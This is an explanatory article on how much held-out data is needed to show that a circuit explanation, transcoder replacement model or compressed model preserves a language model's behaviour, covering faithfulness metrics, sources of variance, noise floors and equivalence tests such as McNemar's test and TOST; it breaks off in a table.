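# How much held-out data it takes to show that an explanation or replacement model preserves a model's behaviour

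## What is being tested when an explanation is checked on a task?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by dividing the network into components and describing what each one does. Nobody can tell whether such a description is right just by reading it. The usual check is to build a second, simpler model that works only in the way the description claims, run it on examples of a narrow task, and compare its answers with the original network's. A close match counts as evidence for the description. Published comparisons often use between about twenty and a few hundred examples, and how much a sample of that size can show is a statistical question. Engineers who compress a model face the same question when they check whether the smaller version still behaves like the larger one.

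The *full model* is the original network, whose behaviour needs explaining. A *replacement model* is any simpler or altered model that researchers run in its place to test an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how closely the replacement model reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task, measured by a stated metric.

### How a circuit becomes a model that runs

A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should supply the next word, "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

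Wang and colleagues tied these steps to attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, others use that signal to keep attention off "John", and another group copies the name that still receives attention, "Mary", into the output. Including supporting heads, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads involved in the task. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections, like this one, proposed as the part that carries out a task.

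A circuit does not run on its own, because its heads normally take input from the rest of the network. As Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, anyone who cuts a connection still has to decide what the component at the far end should receive instead. Researchers therefore use *ablation*, which means running the whole network but overwriting the outputs of the excluded components with values that carry little or no information about the particular prompt. The simplest such value is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, so they used averages instead. They took each average over sentences from the same template but with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the answer. Another method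 runs the full model on a copy of the prompt with different names and uses the resulting values to replace the excluded outputs.

The test also depends on which components the researchers leave intact. Wang and colleagues did not overwrite the network's other main components, the MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which process each position in the text separately). Their test of the IOI circuit therefore ran 26 heads plus every MLP block in GPT-2 small, and a good score is no evidence about what the MLP blocks do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) divides an ablation method into six choices, including the size of the components, the substituted value and the token positions. No two of the published circuit studies it compares made the same six choices.

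### Replacement models built from transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took roughly the opposite route at Anthropic: they kept the attention heads and replaced the MLP blocks. Their substitute is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a large set of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time and many of which correspond to a concept that a person can name. At layer $\ell$ it computes

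$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the network's internal state at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations (JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero). The output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is a reconstruction of the MLP block's output at layer $\ell$, built from the features of every layer up to $\ell$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features.

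Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's reconstruction for the MLP output at every layer. Errors compound because each layer works from the imperfect output of the layers before it. For an 18-layer research model, using the largest transcoder (10 million features), the replacement model's most probable next token matched the full model's on 50% of prompts. Agreement on unfiltered text would presumably be higher, because the researchers filtered out boring tokens by keeping only prompts where the full model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

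To study a single prompt, they used a *local replacement model*, which is closer to the original model. It adds each reconstruction error back in as a constant and freezes the attention patterns at the values they had in the full model. Its output on that prompt equals the full model's by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. Testing that requires disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the downstream effects. One layer after the disturbance, the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer.

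### A task is a distribution and a score

Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset of inputs with their right answers, together with a score that turns a model's output on one input into a number. For a full model $M$ and a circuit $C$, faithfulness is the expected value of some measure $F$ that compares the two on a single example:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[F\big(M(x),\,C(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

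The claim that a circuit performs IOI is about sentences of that type in general, not just the forty or two hundred in a test file. It is therefore better to treat $\mathcal{D}$ as a distribution, a rule that generates inputs, and the test file as a sample from it. Any faithfulness score in a paper is then an estimate of the expected value over $\mathcal{D}$, and another sample would have given a slightly different estimate.

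The rule for IOI is explicit. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so they could draw as many sentences as they liked. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The examples researchers use to find or fit an explanation form the *discovery set*. To count as a test, the estimate has to come from the *held-out set*, which consists of examples from the same task that played no part in finding, fitting or choosing the explanation.

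Changing the scoring rule changes the task, even if the sentences stay the same. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, about twenty points below Wang and colleagues' figure. Different prompts may account for part of the gap, and a stricter scoring rule could account for much of it. Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of only 49% for the right name, which is high enough for it to be more probable than the other name on nearly every prompt, but still occasionally less probable than some third word.

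### The metrics

*Accuracy* is the share of prompts that a model gets right. *Top-1 agreement* takes no account of the right answer. It is the share of prompts on which the replacement model's most probable next token is the same as the full model's, so a replacement that repeats all the full model's mistakes scores 100%. *KL divergence* compares the full set of probabilities that the two models assign to possible next tokens $t$:

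$$D_{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_C)=\sum_t p_M(t)\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows when the replacement gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the full model.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, measured top-1 agreement and KL divergence for transcoder-based replacements of four sizes of the language model Qwen-3. They studied software that lets a model store facts between conversations, and tested three stages of its operation, which were writing a fact, managing the store and reading from it. Averaged over the stages, agreement ranged from 97.3% to 98.7% across the model sizes, and KL divergence stayed below 0.003. Much of the difference from the 50% agreement in *Circuit Tracing* is probably due to the prompts, which here ended in a fixed snippet of code that limits what can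 come next, though the models and transcoders differed too. With 50 prompts per stage, or 150 in all, the replacement disagreed with the original model on two prompts at the best model size and four at the worst.

Circuit studies more often report *normalised faithfulness*:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average score on the task and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate circuit component ablated. For IOI the score is usually the *logit difference*, the model's logit for "Mary" (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus its logit for "John". A ratio of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated one. The ratio can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, and it is unstable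 when the denominator is small. Because it is a ratio of averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a circuit whose logit difference is two units too high on half the prompts and two too low on the other half still scores 1.

The metrics can give very different results for the same circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scores several circuits on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, using only prompts that the full model gets right. One circuit reached an average logit difference of 3.524, or 96% of the full model's 3.661, but gave the right answer on only 66% of the prompts.

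### Two hundred invented prompts

Suppose we run a full model and its replacement on 200 held-out IOI prompts, and count an answer as right when the most probable next token is the correct name.

| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Full model wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The full model's accuracy is 90% and the replacement's is 89%. The *net difference*, the replacement's accuracy minus the full model's, is −1 percentage point, or two prompts. However, exactly one of the models is right on 14 prompts. The share of such examples is the *churn* (also called discordance or flip rate), which is 7% here. Top-1 agreement is between 86% and 93%. The table does not give an exact figure because two wrong answers may or may not be the same.

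Another 200 prompts from the same distribution would give different numbers. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 2.1 points for the full model's 90%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The net difference is the average of a score that is −1 for each prompt where only the full model is right, +1 where only the replacement is right, and 0 otherwise. Its standard error is $\sqrt{(0.07-0.01^2)/200}$, or 1.9 points.

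A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that gives −4.7 to +2.7 points, so the data are consistent with the replacement being nearly five points worse than the full model or slightly better.

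A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim presumed true unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Most often the claim is that there is no difference. If that were so, each of the 14 prompts that divide the models would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 8 to 6 about 79% of the time. That percentage is the *p-value*. By convention, a test rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is below 5%, so this test does not reject it.

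Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A *Type I error* is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and the 5% threshold caps how often that happens. A *Type II error* is failing to reject one that is false. *Power* is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. For a test that looks for a difference, it is the chance of finding a real one. If the replacement is truly two points worse and churn is truly 7%, a test on 200 prompts would find the difference only about one time in five, by the usual normal approximation. Work on circuits seldom examines power. Shi and colleagues, who built a set of hypothesis tests for circuits, say that they did not study Type II error, even for the tests that a circuit passes when the null hypothesis is not rejected.

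### Sample sizes in use

Two hundred prompts is a respectable sample size for this field. The last column below gives the standard error that a rate of 90% would have at each sample size if the examples were independent. It is included only to compare the sample sizes, since several of these studies measured something other than a rate.

| Study | Examples | Use | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
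| Ameisen and colleagues | 20 prompts | comparing predicted with actual effects of ablating features | 6.7 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 sequences of 300 tokens | testing a circuit for repeating earlier text (induction) | 4.7 points |
| Mao and colleagues | 50 prompts per stage and model size | agreement of replacement and full model | 4.2 points |
| Hsu and colleagues | 100 prompts, after discovery on 25 | scoring an IOI circuit | 3.0 points |
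| Rai and colleagues | 200 prompts, after discovery on 600 | scoring a circuit on one variant of a task | 2.1 points |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 260 prompts | scoring graphs of how features influence one another | 1.9 points |

Hsu and colleagues remark that averaging over 10 to 100 examples, depending on the task, typically gives stable performance when searching for a circuit. That may well be true, but a stable search does not narrow the interval around the circuit's later score. If the circuit scores 90% on 100 prompts, the interval still extends about six points either way.

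## Why does the same test give different scores?

A score on a task can change for two reasons even if the model and the test procedure stay the same. Another sample of prompts may be easier or harder, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same prompt differently on the next run. The *law of total variance* separates the two. Let $A(x,\varepsilon)$ be 1 if the model gets prompt $x$ right on a run with random seed $\varepsilon$, and 0 if it does not. Then

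$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, a different Wang from the IOI study) calls the first term data variance and the second prediction variance. Data variance is the spread in the model's success rate across prompts. Prediction variance is the variation on a fixed prompt, averaged over all prompts.

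Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use this split to write the variance of an average score over $N$ prompts with $R$ runs each:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the data variance and $\mu_w$ the prediction variance. More prompts shrink both parts, and more runs shrink only $\mu_w/R$.

Suppose a model always gets 80% of prompts right, always gets 5% wrong, and gets the other 15% right two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy is 90%, its data variance is 0.057 and its prediction variance is 0.033. These add up to 0.09, which equals the $p(1-p)$ in the usual standard error formula, so the standard error for a single run covers both variances.

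| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Answers to generate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 points |

Five hundred answers give a much more precise score when they come from 500 different prompts than when they come from 100 prompts run five times each. Someone who treated the repeated runs as 500 independent answers would report a standard error of 1.3 points when the true figure is 2.5.

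Real models can be even more consistent than this invented one. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words). On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Repeating the runs indefinitely would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Repetition would narrow it more at a higher temperature, or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

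When two models are compared on the same questions, Wang found that the variance in the difference between their scores usually comes more from prediction variance, the random variation in each model's answers, than from data variance. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the data variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the prediction variance remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% typically have to differ by about 8 points for the result to be significant with one answer per problem. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers that to between 2 and 4 points, so repeated sampling may be a substitute for extra examples.

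Most circuit tests read the next-token logits from a single pass through the network, with no random choice of words. Nearly all the variance in their scores therefore comes from the prompts, and repeating a test on the same prompts would reduce it little. One exception is *resample ablation*, which replaces the excluded outputs with those from an altered copy of the prompt. The score on a prompt then depends on which altered copy the researchers drew, and averaging over several copies would reduce that part of the variance.

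### Rounding errors at temperature zero

A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable next token. Computers round the result of every addition, so a total depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. That order changes with the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of prompts in a batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

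Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running four models at temperature zero in 12 hardware and batch configurations. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the configurations. Accuracy would vary about as much if each answer had an independent 50% chance of being correct. The standard deviation was 4.6 points for the other reasoning model and just under 2 points for each of the two ordinary models. All these runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. In the 32-bit format FP32, the variation on AIME'24 almost disappeared for all four models.

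Much of this noise averages out over a longer test, because near-ties on different problems are independent. On MATH500's 500 problems, the same reasoning model produced diverging text on over 90% of them in BF16, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. The problems are also easier, which reduces the variation. Scores on a test that uses only a single next token should vary even less, since a rounding error has only one chance to change each answer.

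Engineers can now remove this variation, with some loss of speed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that earlier work made results repeatable on one type of processor by fixing the order of additions regardless of batch size, which slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. The paper's own method gives bit-for-bit identical results across different types of processor. That makes a score reproducible, but another equally valid order of additions could still have settled a near-tie the other way.

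### Random seeds on tiny benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. They reported standard deviations across seeds of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 problems. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent runs on 30 problems would have a standard deviation of only 9.1 points even if the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Their results table, based on ten seeds per model, lists standard deviations of up to 8.9 points on AIME'24.

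That is still enough to make a model appear to have improved when it has not. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further training. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the three models over ten seeds and found that they scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the model before that training.

They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, an average over ten seeds has a standard error of 1.6 points. This standard error doesn't include the variation from choosing a different 30 problems. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3% on AIME'24 and 39.0% on the following year's 30 problems. The new problems may have been harder, or the older ones may have influenced its training.

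### Choices that more examples do not average out

A standard error does not include the effects of choices that would stay the same if somebody repeated the study with new prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes the effects of these fixed choices, such as the scoring method or the temperature, from variation due to test items, repeated runs and interchangeable prompt wordings. That variation shrinks as researchers average over more items, runs or wordings, but adding items does not reduce the effect of a fixed choice. Researchers can average over several such choices or report how much the score changes between them.

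**Prompt wording.** *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variance in scores into parts due to the prompt wording, the test item and the run. A study that uses only one template cannot estimate the part due to wording. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) tried three templates on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The templates differed in small ways, such as starting with "Question:" or "Q:". Across four models, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst template was 2 to 10 points. By comparison, compressing the models to 4 bits changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points.

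The template figures are rough because each rests on 50 questions, so one question is worth 2 points. If two templates gave different results on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 6 points, and gaps of this size could arise even if wording had no real effect. Zhuang and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory. They also cite earlier work in which format changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 points, so wording can matter a great deal on some tasks.

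**Scoring rules.** When a model answers in free text, a program has to extract the answer before marking it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only this extraction filter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One uncompressed model's accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. Testing on more problems would have narrowed the interval around each figure but would not have closed the gap between them.

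In a small exploratory study, Singh made five changes to the evaluation settings, one at a time, for one uncompressed model and measured the churn against the model's results under the reference settings. Each change produced between 0.84 and 1.59 times the average churn from compressing the model. Changing the extraction filter had the largest effect. A comparison between a full model and a replacement could therefore be badly wrong if the two scores came from different evaluation scripts.

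**Calibration draws.** GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods, which compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Both use a small sample of ordinary text, the calibration set, to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew five calibration sets from the same collection of text and ran both methods with each set, on four models and two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the calibration set.

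The evidence is stronger for MMLU, where the standard deviation across calibration sets was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. Only two of the five reversals were on MMLU. The other three were on GSM8K, in combinations where the average gap between the methods was too small to detect with 1,000 questions, so a change of winner there is less surprising. Averaging over all five calibration sets gave a stable ranking in six of the eight combinations. Researchers who fit a circuit or a transcoder to a sample of data face the same risk, because another sample might have given a different explanation.

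### How the ablation method changes a circuit's score

For circuits, the fixed choice that affects the score most is probably the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested the same circuit in different ways. Cutting individual connections instead of whole attention heads raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% when connections were cut only at the word positions the circuit specifies, which is the version closest to the original hypothesis. Filling in values from one altered prompt instead of an average lowered the score, and so did ablating at every word position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

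Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages for mean ablation, and it depended on the order in which the sentences named the two people. It was also higher when the researchers computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged them than when they divided one average by the other. Some prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Even without those outliers, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit's good average partly reflects errors that cancel.

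The scores differ because each ablation method removes different information, not because of noise. Replacing a value with its average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences share, while replacing it with zero removes that too. The paper illustrates this with a tiny hand-built network that computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Swapping in values from another input doesn't change that information, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes the information, and the network fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

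Replacing a component's output with its value from a paired prompt can similarly miss essential components. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that an essential component may have the same output on both prompts of a pair, so swapping one output for the other changes nothing. Mean ablation detects such a component if its output differs between pairs.

Later results suggest that the choice of ablation method matters most when the test ablates a large part of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested small circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, replacing the rest of the network with values from altered prompts. When the test switched to mean ablation, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits that held up under other ablation methods generally kept most of the network.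 *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) ablated only a small group of attention heads, in a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. The model went back to ordinary arithmetic whether the ablation used zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt.

Recent papers handle the problem in two compatible ways. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores each circuit together with a stated ablation method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with averages. Neither approach needs more held-out prompts.

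### Comparing the full model with itself

Before attributing a disagreement to a replacement model, researchers need to know how often the full model's own answers change between runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested this on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with 25,282 test examples at temperature zero. They first repeated the evaluation with the same command, then changed the hardware or software in ways that should make no difference, and finally tested compressed versions of the model.

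| What differed from the first run | Churn | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 points |
| Another type of processor | 2.7% | +0.14 points |
| Other software to run the model | 2.8% | +0.08 points |
| 8-bit weights | 4.5% | −0.11 points |
| 8-bit attention and stored attention data | 9.0% | −0.79 points |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points |

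The upper four rows give the *noise floor*, the difference between two measurements caused by sampling or run-to-run noise alone. The floor is as high as 2.8%, so a change of processor or software could account for more than half of the 4.5% churn that might otherwise be attributed to compression.

Kübler and colleagues warn against using churn alone to decide whether a compressed model has got worse. Another 8-bit version had 8.7% churn but lost no accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An explanation has to meet a stricter standard. If a replacement is supposed to work in the same way as the full model, it should succeed and fail on the same prompts, and gains on some prompts do not make up for losses on others. Churn above the noise floor therefore counts against the replacement even when the net difference is zero.

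The control has to run under the same conditions as the test. A replacement model often runs through different code from the original, and sometimes in a different number format or batch size. The closest control is the full model run through the replacement's code, with nothing ablated or substituted, and scored with the same script. If researchers also want to claim that a result holds across templates, they should measure how much the full model's answers change between templates.

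A small sample can easily miss the noise floor. If the true rate is 1.3%, a repeat run would show no churn about half the time on 50 prompts and about 7% of the time on 200. Mao and colleagues' best replacement disagreed with its original on 2 of 150 prompts, which is also 1.3%. The floor for their task may well be lower, since they compared single next tokens, but two disagreements are too few to tell whether the replacement or the rounding caused them. When a rule generates the prompts, as in IOI, researchers can measure the floor on thousands of them without using any of the held-out set.

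## Why is "no significant difference" not proof of equivalence?

On the 200 invented prompts, the replacement model was one percentage point less accurate than the full model, and the significance test gave a p-value of 79%. This result does not show that the two models are equivalent, though a paper might report it as "no significant difference" and then treat them as if they were. The test assumes equal accuracy, and with 200 prompts it can reject that assumption only if the gap is fairly large. With 20 prompts, it would have been even less likely to reject it.

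An explanation is more likely to pass a test for "no significant difference" when the sample is small. ASTM, a standards organisation, explains in its guidance on comparing measurements that the ordinary test directly limits the risk of declaring a difference that does not exist, but the risk of missing a real one depends on the sample size. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2023) write in *Logistic Regression Equivalence* that such tests can create "perverse incentives", and give the example of a computerised exam for diagnosing learning disabilities. Its developers would have to pay for separate versions if men and women differed, so they benefit from a small or noisy sample.

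An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that two things are the same. Researchers first choose a *margin*, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and conclude that the two are equivalent only if the data refute this assumption. A small sample therefore makes it harder to show that an explanation preserves the model's behaviour.

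### A circuit test that presumes equivalence

Shi and colleagues built three strict tests for circuits, and all three presume that the circuit is good. Their equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the full model on each input. If the two are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time. With $\Delta$ as the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

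$$H_0:\ \left|\,P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\,\right|<\epsilon$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so a circuit that wins on 40% to 60% of inputs counts as equivalent. Although this is called an equivalence test, it presumes equivalence, which is the reverse of what a standard equivalence test does.

The independence test ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the network. The null hypothesis is that the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores, as they should be if the circuit alone produces the behaviour. The minimality test removes one connection at a time from the circuit. For comparison, it adds random paths to the circuit and removes connections from those. The null hypothesis is that removing the real connection changes the score more than removing a random one does in at least 90% of cases. If the test rejects this for any connection, the circuit contains an unnecessary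 connection.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four are the IOI circuit, the induction circuit, the circuit for completing Python documentation (docstrings), and a "greater-than" circuit. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first.

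| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | none, all ties | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | disputed |

The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a pass. The caption of its results table says that a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, which would make the Tracr circuits failures and the IOI circuit a success. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the text and the appendix treat a retained null hypothesis as a pass, and the p-values fit that reading. For independence, the induction circuit has a tick and a p-value of 0.669, while the IOI circuit has a cross and a p-value of 0.01. It is less clear whether the docstring circuit passes minimality.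 The table and main text say that it does, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits do, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stand out from the random ones.

A pass therefore means that the data failed to reject the circuit, and how easily that happens depends on the number of inputs. If the circuit wins on $w$ of $n$ inputs, the p-value for the equivalence test is

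$$p=\sum_{k\,:\,|k/n-1/2|\,\ge\,|w/n-1/2|}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^{\,k}\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

The value 0.6 is the edge of the tolerated range, where a lopsided result is most likely under the null hypothesis. The table below applies the formula to a circuit that, like the IOI circuit, wins on about 24% of inputs.

| Inputs | Wins for the circuit | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.18 | pass |
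| 25 | 6 | 0.07 | pass |
| 50 | 12 | 0.01 | fail |
| 100 | 24 | below 0.001 | fail |

If this circuit's true win rate is 24%, it would pass the test on ten inputs about 73% of the time, and a researcher could then report that it had passed a strict test of equivalence. With six inputs or fewer, the test cannot reject any circuit. Even one that loses to the model on all six passes, with a p-value of 0.051. If the test instead required evidence of equivalence, with the tolerance kept at 0.1, no circuit could pass with fewer than about 70 inputs, even if the wins split evenly.

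The failures in the paper are solid evidence, because the tests assume in the circuit's favour unless the data show otherwise. The passes are weaker evidence. The measured dependence between the full model and what remained after removing the circuit was 0.001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, yet only the induction circuit passed. Its dataset has only 40 sequences, and a smaller sample could produce this pattern, though the values are rounded and may not be comparable across tasks. The minimality test is also lenient, because it divides the 5% threshold by the number of connections tested, which makes each unnecessary connection harder to detect.

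The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes. Ties are another problem. The Tracr circuits match their models exactly, so they never score higher, and their win rate of zero would count as a gross violation of the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues recognise that the test cannot handle this case and leave those circuits out of the calculation.

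### McNemar's test

When answers are either right or wrong, most prompts are ties. The coin-toss test on the 200 invented prompts ignored the ties. It was the exact two-sided form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the full model gets right and $c$ the number that only the replacement gets right. Here $b = 8$ and $c = 6$.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, because they want to know only whether a compressed model has got worse:

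$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 8 against 6, this gives a p-value of 0.40. They combine several benchmarks in three ways, including pooling all the examples, and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%.

The test detected a drop of just 0.29 points when Llama-3.3 70B ran with 8-bit attention, while none of the four control runs that set the noise floor had a p-value below 0.56. Across 20,282 examples, about 450 answers went from right to wrong and about 395 went the other way, which gave a pooled p-value of 0.025. With only 200 prompts and the same proportion of changed answers, the test would have about a 7% chance of detecting such a drop, according to the normal approximation. That is barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

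Another compressed version of the same model lost 0.20 points and was not flagged, with a pooled p-value of 0.06. It would be odd to call one version damaged and the other lossless. Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse. Singh objects more broadly that they test for a difference, whereas a claim of equivalence needs evidence that the difference is small.

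### Two one-sided tests

The standard way to provide that evidence is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which SAS's *TOST Equivalence Test*, a page of software documentation, traces to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. For a margin of $m$ points of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Declare $m$ before looking at the results.
2. Set up two null hypotheses. One is that the replacement is worse by $m$ or more, and the other is that it is better by $m$ or more.
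3. Estimate the net difference $\hat\delta$ and its standard error $SE$ from the paired results.
4. Calculate how far the estimate is from each edge of the margin, in standard errors:

$$z_{\text{lower}}=\frac{\hat\delta+m}{SE},\qquad z_{\text{upper}}=\frac{m-\hat\delta}{SE}$$

5. Convert each into a one-sided p-value and take the larger. If it is below 5%, conclude that the models are equivalent within $m$ points.

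The invented data have a net difference of −1 point and a standard error of 1.87 points. With a 2-point margin, the lower edge is 0.53 standard errors below the observed difference (p = 0.30), so the claim fails. With a 5-point margin, the lower edge is 2.14 standard errors below it (p = 0.016), so the claim succeeds.

Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer as the two tests. Here the interval runs from −4.1 to +2.1 points, which fits inside ±5 but not ±2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The true difference cannot be beyond both edges of the margin at once, so the overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still 5%. Some researchers use the stricter 95% interval, which leads to the same conclusions here.

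Running both tests on samples of different sizes, with the same proportions of wins and losses, shows how they pull in opposite directions.

| Prompts | Only full model right / only replacement right | McNemar p-value | 90% interval (points) | Within 2 points? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 / 3 | 1.00 | −5.3 to +3.3 | not shown | not shown |
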